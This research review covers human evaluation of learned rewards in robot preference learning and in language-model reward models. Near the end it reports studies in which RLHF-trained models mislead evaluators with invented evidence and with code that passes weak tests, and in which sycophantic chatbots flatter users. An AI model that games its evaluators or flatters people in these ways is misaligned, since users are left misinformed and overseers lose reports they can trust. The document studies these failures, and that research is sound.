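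Practitioners normally train an agent on a reward and watch what it does. The researchers left this out because training takes too long for a user study. The results therefore show that TAC may be better than a list of total rewards, but not whether it is better than the usual method. Participants also worked with someone else's preferences and choice of features, so the study did not test how well people decide what to reward, which may be the harder part of the job.

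Muslimani and colleagues also trained a reward function on all 148 of the expert's choices, with no manual tuning. Agents trained with it landed on the pad 70% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for participants who had TAC. This result supports learning the weights instead of setting them by hand, although the learning algorithm had about ten times as many of the expert's choices as the participants saw.

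### Understanding what a reward favours

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people who understand a robot's learned reward should be able to teach the robot more efficiently, because they can see where that reward differs from what they want.

Two tests of understanding recur in later experiments. In a feature ranking test, participants rank the features by their importance in the robot's reward. In a best demonstration test, they identify the behaviour that would score highest under that reward. Suppose the coffee-carrying arm has learned the swapped weights, and participants have read an explanation of its reward. They should answer that the arm gives more weight to the laptop than to the person and will choose route B over route A, even though it ought to do the opposite.

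*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) proposes four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches the robot's, and tests them in an experiment with people. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, found two components. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting behaviour is. Sanneman and Shah (2023) published the validation separately in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*.

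The split resembles the one between weight alignment and behaviour regret. A person who believes that the arm has the correct weights will predict its behaviour perfectly if route C is available, because both sets of weights choose C. They would pass a best demonstration test in that scene but fail a feature ranking test. Researchers who use only one of these tests could overestimate how well people understand the robot.

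*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compares several ways of explaining a reward. When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Giving them direct information about the reward worked well regardless of the number of features, but full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which simplify the reward, were the most effective explanations apart from direct information. For complex rewards, they were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings.

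An abstraction might describe the arm as avoiding "electronics" instead of giving separate weights for a laptop, a phone and a tablet. This is easier to remember, but it can hide the error that the person needs to find. If the arm has learned weights of 2, 2 and 0, a single average weight of 1.3 would hide that it does not avoid the tablet.

Sanneman and Tucker (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff*, varied this loss of detail systematically. They gave participants abstractions that differed in complexity and in distortion, meaning how far the abstraction departs from the full reward. Participants completed tests of understanding and NASA-TLX in a navigation task and a task about colours. Workload rose with the complexity of the abstraction, so a designer has to decide how much accuracy is worth the extra effort. They found that the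 right abstraction depended on the domain, the context and the user.

All of these experiments test whether people can learn what a reward favours from an explanation of it. They do not test whether people would then notice that the reward differs from what they want, or whether they could teach the robot something better. An experiment could test both by giving participants a robot with a known error, showing them the explanation, having them answer ten more queries, and then measuring behaviour regret. Direct explanations also need a reward with features that people can name, and a neural network reward may not have such features.

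### Noticing that an agent has got worse

Most users will have to judge whether their feedback helped by watching a robot before and after an update, without ever seeing its reward function. *Assessing Policy Updates* tests this with 280 people recruited online, who trained an agent to collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. The researchers assigned the reward: 4 for a blue ball, 2 for green, −2 for red, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step.

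In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected any action they disagreed with. The system then selected whichever of several policies agreed best with the corrections so far. The researchers had trained these policies in advance on different rewards, so a switch could make the agent worse, and they told participants this. Participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep, except in the control group, where every update took effect automatically.

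One group saw this comparison on the board they had just given feedback on, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The researchers then checked each choice against the policies' average scores on 18 boards.

When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the familiar board made the right choice 42% of the time, while people who saw the board with the largest difference did so 73% of the time (p = 0.0002). The analysis seems to treat each person's choices as independent, so the p-value is probably too small, but the gap of 31 percentage points is large.

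The familiar board was better for the narrower purpose of judging a helpful update's effect on that board. People who saw it were right 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the group that saw the largest difference. But a familiar board can hide errors that appear elsewhere.

Automatic updates improved the agent's average score 65% of the time in the control group, so a person could reach 65% overall accuracy by accepting every update and never noticing a harmful one. Researchers should therefore report results for harmful updates separately, as this study does.

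At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a final game for a bonus. People who had seen the largest differences delegated to the agent more often than those who had seen random boards (p = 0.02). The comparisons with the other two groups were not quite significant, even with one-sided tests. The largest-difference group was the only one in which people who delegated had better agents than those who did not (p = 0.006), which suggests that people in this group were responding to the agent's quality.

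It is unclear how many participants made the right decision, because the study compares the agents' scores with one another and not with the participants' own. The bonus depended on the score, so participants should have delegated only if the agent played better than they did. On average, people in every group rated the agent as less skilled than themselves. If they were right, many of those who delegated earned less than they could have.

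A satisfaction questionnaire would not have revealed the main result. Average satisfaction with the demonstrations was 4.98 for the familiar board, 4.90 for the largest difference and 4.61 for a random board, and these scores did not differ significantly. People who saw the familiar board even gave the demonstrations higher ratings for helping them see the effect of their feedback (5.06 against 4.55, p = 0.042).

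The more useful demonstration used the board where the scores differed most, and the researchers needed the ground-truth reward to find it. A robot that is still learning what its user wants does not have that reward. It could instead look for situations where the two policies behave most differently, but some of those differences might not matter to the user. The study does not show whether people would detect harmful updates as well from demonstrations chosen this way.

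### Comparing behaviour blind

In a blind comparison, people choose between two policies' behaviour without knowing which system produced which. This removes several influences on ratings, such as loyalty to a robot they have spent half an hour teaching or the belief that the newer system must be better. Blind comparisons also don't require a ground-truth reward.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to test a robot that drives off-road in simulation. Their reward model learned from 350 preference queries in which people also ticked reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Some versions added a regularisation term that discouraged large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next. The researchers then trained policies on the ordinary task reward plus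 the learned reward, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2.

Three annotators judged matched pairs of trajectories labelled only A and B, in random order, and could skip a pair. These are the average rates at which they preferred each policy, with the share of trips on which the robot reached its goal without a collision:

| Reward model trained on | Preferred (weight 0.1) | Preferred (weight 0.2) | Reached goal (weight 0.1) | Reached goal (weight 0.2) |
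|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 33% | 23% | 67% | 65% |
| Preferences and reasons | 65% | 67% | 73% | 68% |
| Preferences, regularised | 68% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Preferences and reasons, regularised | 67% | 80% | 78% | 73% |

The paper describes adding reasons as raising the subjective score from 33% to 65%, but it does not say which policy each one competed against. The last three probably each competed against the first, since their average scores of 67% at the lower weight and 76% at the higher weight leave 33% and 24% for their opponent. If so, the 33% and the 65% are largely the scores of opposing policies in the same contests, and the result is only that annotators preferred the policy trained with reasons about two-thirds of the time.

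Regularisation alone did at least as well as reasons, and adding reasons to it made no clear difference. The blind comparison therefore supports the claim that the preference-only reward could be improved, but not the claim that people need to give reasons. Directly comparing the regularised policies with and without reasons would have tested the second claim better.

With three annotators, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 65% is about 48% to 83%, which includes 50%, or no preference. For the 67% at the higher weight, it is about 55% to 78%. These intervals treat the annotators as a random sample of the people whose preferences matter, but Nayak and colleagues do not say who the annotators were. If they had also answered the training queries, their choices would show that the robot had learned what they wanted. If they had no part in the project, the result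 would suggest that other people share the trainers' preferences.

Researchers should report how many pairs annotators skipped. Suppose annotators skip 60 of 100 pairs and prefer the new policy in 26 of the remaining 40. The preference rate among those 40 is 65%, but in most of the 100 pairs annotators saw no difference worth choosing over. Researchers should also report the number of pairs in which one robot crashed. Almost anyone would prefer the robot that did not crash, so those pairs provide little evidence about the subtler preferences that a learned reward is supposed to capture.

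Blind annotators see only behaviour, and here the policy was trained on a mixture of the task reward and the learned reward. They could have preferred this policy even if the learned reward contained serious errors, as long as the task reward kept those errors from showing in its behaviour. To test the learned reward itself, the researchers could have trained another policy on that reward alone and included it in the same comparison, with some pairs from rearranged scenes.

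## Explaining why satisfaction and reward recovery disagree

People who teach a robot may base their ratings more on the experience of teaching it than on what it learned, whereas blind annotators judge only what it does. Three studies measured both the learning and the teacher's experience. In two of them, people's ratings barely changed despite a large improvement in learning.

### Faster learning and no better ratings

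In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues (2022) had 30 people teach Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Pepper began with a movement that narrowly missed. One group rated each attempt from one to five stars, and the other watched two attempts and chose the better one. Each session ended after five hits in a row or 80 attempts.

In one condition, Pepper adopted an average of the last ten movements after every ten star ratings, weighted towards the ones with the most stars. In the other, it adopted the movement the person preferred after every choice. It did not learn a reward function in either condition, so the study can show whether ratings follow performance, but not whether they follow the accuracy of a learned reward.

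Pepper first got the ball in the cup after an average of 19 attempts with preferences and 36 with star ratings (p < 0.01). Hindemith and colleagues expected people to rate the preference system more highly as well. None of their seven questionnaire measures differed significantly between the two systems, and star ratings had slightly better averages on the five measures where it is clear whether a higher or lower score is better.

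One measure was how successful participants thought Pepper had been, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.73 with preferences and 4.18 with stars. The paper does not state the group sizes, but its test statistics fit 14 and 15 completed questionnaires. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then

$$(3.73 - 4.18) \pm 2.05 \times 0.82 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{14} + \frac{1}{15}} = -0.45 \pm 0.62$$

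or −1.07 to 0.17. (With 15 people in each group, it would be −1.06 to 0.16.) The two systems may have seemed equally successful, or people may have thought the star system a full point better. The result is too imprecise to show that the ratings were equivalent, but it leaves little room for the advantage that Hindemith and colleagues expected. If preferences did raise ratings of success, they probably raised them by less than a fifth of a point.

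The faster learning could have come from the algorithm rather than the participants. To check, Hindemith and colleagues replaced the participants with two cameras that measured how far the ball was from the cup, and ran each algorithm 30 times.

| | First hit, people | First hit, cameras | Share of hits, people | Share of hits, cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-rating algorithm | 36.0 | 24.1 | 18% | 25% |
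| Preference algorithm | 18.9 | 27.9 | 30% | 19% |

With cameras, the star-rating algorithm had significantly more hits, and the difference in first hits was not significant. The preference algorithm therefore had no built-in advantage, and Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people were better at giving preferences. In interviews, many who gave stars said that they had become stricter. At first they gave high ratings when the ball came near the rim, and later only when it went in. (The text puts the number at ten, while a table of the interview results counts six.)

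But the cameras also gave the star-rating algorithm exact distances, while people could give it only five levels, so some of the human disadvantage may come from the coarse scale rather than inconsistent judgement. Rounding the camera distances to five levels would have separated these two effects.

Participants had little reason to notice the faster learning. Pepper eventually learned the skill for all but one person in each group, and every session that met the stopping rule ended with five hits in a row. Preferences didn't save time either. Sessions averaged 432 seconds with preferences and 389 with stars, and the difference was not significant.

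### Better recovery and the same workload

In the coffee-carrying study, Merker and colleagues compared using the informed prior alone, an explanation alone, both, and neither. When they gave the explanation, they told participants what the robot was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asked them to focus on that when choosing.

Both changes improved recovery (p < 0.001 for each), and combining them improved it by more than the two separate gains added together (p = 0.002).

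| Condition | Reward recovery | Workload, from 0 to 100 | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | Lowest | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | Higher | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | Higher | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both changes | Highest | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The middle two rows are the most useful comparison. The explanation and the prior each improved recovery by a similar amount on their own, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.976). But workload fell by about seven points with the explanation and did not fall with the prior. An explanation makes it simpler for the participant to weigh up routes. The prior changes the robot's starting beliefs and therefore its questions, but the participant still has to weigh up the same kinds of routes without that help.

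The design also kept the informed prior from reducing the number of queries, because every participant answered ten queries for each of two tasks in every condition, however quickly the robot learned. If participants had stopped once the robot reached a set accuracy, the prior might have reduced the number of queries, and perhaps the workload too.

On average, participants ranked the two conditions with explanations ahead of the two without, although the overall test of the rankings was not significant. That test covers any difference among the four conditions, so it has less power to detect this particular one than a direct comparison would. Comparing only explanations with no explanations would give a p-value of about 0.05, but this is weak evidence because the comparison would be chosen after seeing the ranks.

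Some participants liked being told what the robot was unsure about. Others wanted to balance the objectives themselves, or did not know how much priority to give the one the robot named. Simulations supported these concerns. When the earlier teaching had neglected a single feature, the advantage of explanations peaked after a few queries and then shrank, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the rest. An explanation can therefore make teaching easier while limiting what the robot eventually learns.

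Explanations also made queries easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026). They did not significantly improve a third measure, "expression" (p = 0.113). Merker and colleagues describe it as whether people felt able to tell the robot what it needed to learn, but its two items are about whether the queries covered important parts of the task or were wasted on things that did not matter. Someone who felt able to express themselves could still score low because all the queries were about the laptop.

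Merker and colleagues also compared workload in the two explanation conditions with data from an earlier study, in which 12 other people corrected the arm by moving it physically:

| | Preference queries | Physical demonstrations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

About two-thirds of the 6.8-point gap in overall workload comes from the physical demand item, and choosing between routes clearly takes less physical effort than pushing an arm. The comparison is much weaker evidence about mental effort, because the 95% confidence interval for the last row runs from roughly 9 points in favour of demonstrations to 15 in favour of queries, and the two groups had no shared task against which to judge their ratings.

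### Recovery and workload improving together

The 25 participants in the *CRED* study gave the new method better scores on both sides. These are the medians:

| Method | Correlation with true reward, tabletop | Correlation with true reward, navigation | Workload | Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random routes in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
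| Routes based on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

All the differences between the new method and the two baselines were significant, except the one with random routes in tabletop recovery.

Between the two baselines, however, random routes led to better recovery than routes based on the best guess, but people found them harder to compare and more demanding. *CRED* does not report a significance test for those differences, so they may be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that random routes vary a lot, which helps the algorithm, but may not reach the goal, which makes them odd to choose between.

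Each of the new method's routes is the best under some guess about the weights, so the routes are all sensible attempts at the task but still differ in ways that matter. This probably explains why recovery and workload improved together, and it suggests that designers should not expect every improvement in accuracy to reduce workload as well.

*CRED* also concludes that users preferred the new method, but its reported results cover workload and ease of choosing and include no ranking of the methods or rating of satisfaction. Someone can find the questions easy to answer and still dislike what the robot does afterwards.

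### What participants could see

Participants can't object to an error they haven't seen. The ball-collecting experiment directly supports this explanation, since a more revealing demonstration helped people detect harmful updates without significantly changing their satisfaction.

It may also apply to the coffee-carrying study. Participants watched three good example routes and then answered queries, but the published procedure does not include showing them what the robot had learned. If they never saw this, reward recovery could have affected their rankings only through the queries.

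This explanation does not fit the cup-and-ball study, where people watched every attempt and could easily see whether the ball went in. But *Grounding Insight* (2026) reports that people watching a robot learn often mistake exploration for random movement, overlook gradual improvement, and treat visible success as the sign of learning. A robot whose attempts get steadily closer may therefore seem to learn nothing until the ball first goes in.

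Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, found better judgement when people watched clips from the beginning, middle and end of training. Thirty-four observers estimated how much of the task each of two simulated robots had learned. Their average estimates rose steadily and were higher for the cleaning robot early on and for the robot arm later, as were the robots' actual rewards. Averages can be accurate even when many individuals are wrong, and the researchers had told the observers how each robot earned reward. Still, the study suggests that people can follow progress if they are asked about it at several points. Hindemith and colleagues asked only at the end, when nearly every robot had learned the skill.

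### Ratings of the teaching

People may be rating how it felt to teach the robot rather than what it learned. This explanation has the strongest direct evidence, because two studies changed the teaching while learning stayed about the same.

In the coffee-carrying study, the prior and the explanation had similar effects on recovery but different effects on workload. In the study by Habibian and colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to questions that revealed what the robot had learned, but did not rate its final behaviour significantly differently. In their simulations, the two robots learned equally quickly, and simulated users who saw purely informative questions understood the robot's progress no better than those who saw random ones.

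The study with the marker-passing arm and Blossom also fits this pattern, but it is only indirect evidence because it did not measure reward recovery with its participants.

Researchers could test the explanation more directly by pairing each teacher with a second person who only watches the finished robot. If teachers rated two systems differently and watchers did not, the difference would come from the teaching. If both groups preferred the same system, their preference would probably come from the robot's behaviour.

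### Ceilings and missing comparisons

Ratings may already be so close to the maximum that a better system can't score much higher, as in the vibration study. None of the three studies here tested this explanation directly, and their results mostly count against it. The group that taught Pepper with preferences rated its success 3.73 out of 5, which left room for a higher rating. Workload in the coffee-carrying study was already low, but explanations still reduced it. The explanation also can't apply to rankings, because they have no maximum score.

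The robots' performance may instead have reached a ceiling. If nearly every robot has learned to catch the ball by the end, honest final ratings will be similar for all of them. Hindemith and colleagues favour this explanation, and could test it by stopping every session after 25 attempts, when more of the robots taught with preferences should have had a hit.

In the cup-and-ball study, satisfaction and reward recovery may also disagree because each person taught with only one method and had nothing to compare it with. Someone whose robot took 36 attempts had no way of knowing that 19 was possible. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by randomly assigning some teachers to try both methods and others to try one. The lack of a comparison can't be the whole explanation, because every participant in the coffee-carrying study tried all four conditions and the informed prior still made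 no detectable difference to their workload.

### Errors that make no visible difference

A participant may be right to be satisfied with an inaccurate reward, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Simulations such as the ten-feature driving task show this effect directly, but none of the three studies shows that it caused people's ratings to differ from reward recovery.

Merker and colleagues give a related example, in which a real robot arm carried a knife around a kitchen. When the earlier teaching had neglected the stove, their method scored much higher than the standard one, yet some of the routes looked fairly similar. The ground-truth score used the distance to the centre of the cooktop, and the stove is large enough that the arm could pass close to its edge while staying far from the centre. A person watching would reasonably care about the edge, which the score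 didn't capture, so a low rating of the higher-scoring robot would not have been a mistake.

When the teaching didn't cover a cat on the counter, the knife passed noticeably closer to the cat under the standard method. An error in the recovered reward can therefore be dangerous or barely visible in the same kitchen, depending on which feature is wrong.

### Evidence from other software

Researchers in human-computer interaction have much more data on whether people's opinions match their performance. In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) analyzed raw data from 73 studies and found an average correlation of 0.16 between effectiveness (such as making few errors) and satisfaction (95% confidence interval about 0.10 to 0.23). At that correlation, differences in effectiveness would account for less than 3% of the variation in satisfaction.

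The relationship was weak, but it was in the expected, positive direction in 86% of the studies. People's error rate was about 13% with the interfaces they preferred and 18% with the ones they did not. In six studies, people also assessed their own success, and their assessments correlated with actual success at an average of 0.22, which was not significantly different from zero.

Unreliable questionnaires explain only a little of the weak correlation. Scales that researchers wrote themselves had an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.74, and correcting for that much unreliability would raise the correlation only from 0.16 to about 0.19. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since Hornbæk and Law asked for data from 386 studies and could use less than a fifth of them.

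*Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) found stronger relationships in 90 usability tests, mostly of business software. When people rated each task just after doing it, their satisfaction correlated at 0.44 to 0.51 with completing the task, working quickly and avoiding errors. When they rated the whole product at the end, the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.25. An overall rating combines many tasks, and people may have forgotten some of them.

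Preference-learning studies could follow this example by asking for a rating after each demonstration of what the robot has learned. Even then, the correlations may be lower than for software, because a person teaching a robot cannot see its weights, while someone filling in an expense report can usually tell whether they have finished it.

Ratings can lead evaluators to choose the wrong system, as *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows. A weak correlation between individuals does not prove this on its own. Participants in the study judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time advised them, and explained its advice either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

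Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the lists and 65% trusted the AI more when it gave lists. But the lists were less helpful when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with lists and 63% with example plates (p = 0.01). When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either, so overall accuracy was similar.

In another experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own. This time, 62% preferred the example plates. Buçinca and colleagues think predicting the AI's decision forced people to study its explanations, whereas people making their own decisions could avoid that effort. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

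Teaching a robot may be more like the prediction task than like everyday use. Participants have to study each route to answer preference queries, while someone using the robot at home just wants coffee. Ratings collected right after teaching might therefore change once people start using the robot, though this would need a separate test.

### When the user's taste is the standard

Satisfaction is sometimes the right goal, for example when choosing how a controller should vibrate or how gently a robot should hand over a cup. If somebody tries the alternatives and is still happy with the robot's behaviour months later, a low correlation between the learned weights and those a researcher wrote down is not a good reason to change it.

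In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), people's judgements sometimes differed from the programmed reward. Five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's total reward displayed above it to help with close calls. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other robot's movement looked clumsy or indirect. The paper gives an example of this disagreement but doesn't report how often it occurred.

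The coffee-carrying and *CRED* studies can't settle such cases because both assigned participants a reward to teach. A participant who disliked that reward might teach it accurately and still give the result a low rating.

Satisfaction counts as success only if people have seen the behaviour that matters, including how the robot handles difficult situations. A single final rating of a smooth route does not meet this condition. Blind choices between behaviours in new scenes come much closer, and the same choices can be held out to test the learned reward.

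The user's taste is also a limited standard when other people are affected. The person in the chair beside the table may not be the one who taught the arm. If route B carries the coffee over that person's lap, the teacher's satisfaction with the route does not make the reward correct.

### Reading the four combinations

Satisfaction and recovery are high or low only relative to a baseline, such as a rival system or a fixed default. If neither measure differs significantly between systems, researchers need an equivalence test before they call the systems equal.

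| Satisfaction | Recovery | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The system works, or a sensible default would have done as well | Compare with a fixed default and with a reward learned from somebody else |
| High | Low | The error is hidden or harmless, or the ground truth is wrong for this person | Offer a blind choice between behaviours on which the learned reward and the ground truth disagree |
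| Low | High | The teaching is unpleasant, or the person dislikes the assigned reward | Have people who did no teaching rate the behaviour, and ask teachers to rate the best behaviour under the ground truth |
| Low | Low | The algorithm or its queries are poor, or the answers are | Give the same queries to a simulated teacher, and repeat some with the participant |

High satisfaction with low recovery is the most dangerous combination, because nobody has a reason to complain. Suppose participants like the coffee-carrying arm, but it has learned the swapped weights. Researchers can show them routes A and B without saying which one the arm would choose. If they pick A, they were satisfied only because they had not seen the error. If they pick B and were teaching their own preferences, the ground truth is probably wrong. If they pick B but were teaching an assigned reward, they may have misunderstood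 or ignored it. If they have no preference, the error may be harmless in that scene, but researchers should test other scenes before concluding that it is harmless everywhere.

When satisfaction and reward recovery are both low, a simulated teacher can supply correct answers, as the cameras did in the cup-and-ball study. If the system still fails, better instructions for participants will not fix it. If it succeeds, the problem lies in the participants' answers, and the repeated queries will help show whether people were inconsistent or had consistently understood the task differently.

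## Evaluating reward models for language models with people

A reward model for a language model scores written answers to a prompt, which is a user's question or request. It is a large neural network, so researchers can't check it by comparing weights. Developers train it on the pooled choices of many annotators, and the usual test is how many held-out choices from the same pool it predicts.

Testing how often a reward model agrees with annotators counts their shared mistakes as correct. Suppose the test has 100 pairs of answers, each with one accurate and one inaccurate answer, and annotators always pick the answer that looks more convincing, which is the accurate one in 80 pairs and the inaccurate one in the other 20. A reward model that has learned to reward convincing answers will score 100%, and one that has learned to reward accurate answers will score 80%. More annotators of the same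 kind won't help, because they will make the same 20 mistakes. A language model trained with the higher-scoring reward model will then learn to write convincing answers even when they are inaccurate.

Pooling annotators' preferences can also produce a reward that matches none of them. If 60% of annotators always prefer the shorter of two answers and 40% always prefer the longer, the Bradley-Terry model learns a weak preference for short answers, with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. On these pairs, the reward model can't predict more than 60% of the annotators' choices correctly unless it is told which annotator is choosing.

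Asking annotators what they value does not reliably show which features of an answer they rate highly. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Features the survey did not mention, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based estimates of the seven qualities. A longer answer may be more useful, and a quality like truthfulness is difficult to estimate from the text alone, so this doesn't prove that people were fooled by length.

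### Benchmarks and what they predict

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and answers, with labels for which answers are better. The score is usually the share of these comparisons that the reward model gets right. Developers care more about the language model they end up with. They can use the reward model to pick the best of several answers, a method called best-of-N, or to train the language model with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO.

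*RewardBench 2* (2025) sets benchmark scores beside the results of both methods. These are the eight reward models that it classes as strong and "on-policy", which roughly means closely matched to the language model in training:

| Benchmark score | Best-of-N result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
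| 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |

The benchmark scores differ by 13 points, but the PPO results differ by only 1.2, and the best PPO result came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. Across the eight reward models, the benchmark score correlates at about 0.35 with the best-of-N result and −0.22 with the PPO result. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. A benchmark may still be useful for weeding out poor reward models, none of which are in this group, but it would have been little help to a developer choosing among good ones.

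There is not yet convincing evidence either that benchmarks for personalised reward models, which try to predict one person's choices, predict how well those models work in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its ranking of reward models with their results in use. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. However, the published figures match what a comparison of only six reward models would produce, and with six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant.

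One reason for the weak relationship may be that reward models pick the right answer for the wrong reason, like the robot that learned to push a spoon forward instead of towards the mouth. *R-Align* (2026) tests this with generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose. The accuracy of their choices correlated only weakly with the performance of the language models trained with them. A score that also took the reasoning into account correlated much more strongly, at 0.947 on one benchmark. If this holds up elsewhere, benchmark designers should collect reasons as well as choices, though someone would have to check that the reference reasons are sound.

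### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and correctness separately, before and after training. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

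They trained the question-answering model on two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the general one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They meant this to imitate the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

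Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced the work.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
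| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They weren't putting in less effort, since the readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

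The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often when arguing for a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

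The conditions made it easy to mislead people. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The programming reward was weak by design, so it is not surprising that the model learned to satisfy simple tests. The question-answering results are harder to dismiss, because the general reward came from a widely used source of human preferences and nobody had designed it to be exploitable. Both language models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, and the experiment does not show whether a stronger model would mislead people more or simply be right more often.

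### Flattering answers

Much of the more recent work concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. A flattering answer about someone's own behaviour is harder to check than a wrong answer about a passage, and the person has a reason to like it.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them to be wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

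Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to ask the same source again. In the live chats, they trusted both the competence and the integrity of the flattering chatbot about 0.4 points more on an eight-point scale. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

The imagined disputes test whether ratings follow correctness better than the live chats do, because the forum's verdict gives at least a rough standard. In the live chats nobody knew who had been right, so some of the people who felt more justified may have been right to feel that way. The other chatbot was also harsh. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have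 rated it lower because it condemned them, and there was no neutral chatbot to compare it with.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people chatted briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So people who preferred the sycophantic chatbot did not necessarily think its advice was better.

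Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the same language model: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be more or less sycophantic. After a simulated user repeatedly pressed them to accept wrong answers, the accurate version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the one with no special instructions with 59.6%, and the most sycophantic one with 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate version about half a point lower than the others for satisfaction and about three-quarters of a point lower for respect.

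This does not show that people preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks, and a discussion of the four-day week has no answer key. The accurate version may also have been colder in tone, which the instructions did not control.

People rated the ordinary version as highly as the two sycophantic ones, which suggests that extra flattery does little to improve ratings. Other studies suggest the same. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings improved as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell once the replies became openly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people chat with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one before making decisions, many of them for money. After each chat, participants chose whether to use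 the same chatbot in a later conversation, and a few of these choices took effect. The paper concludes that market forces are not pushing towards greater sycophancy.

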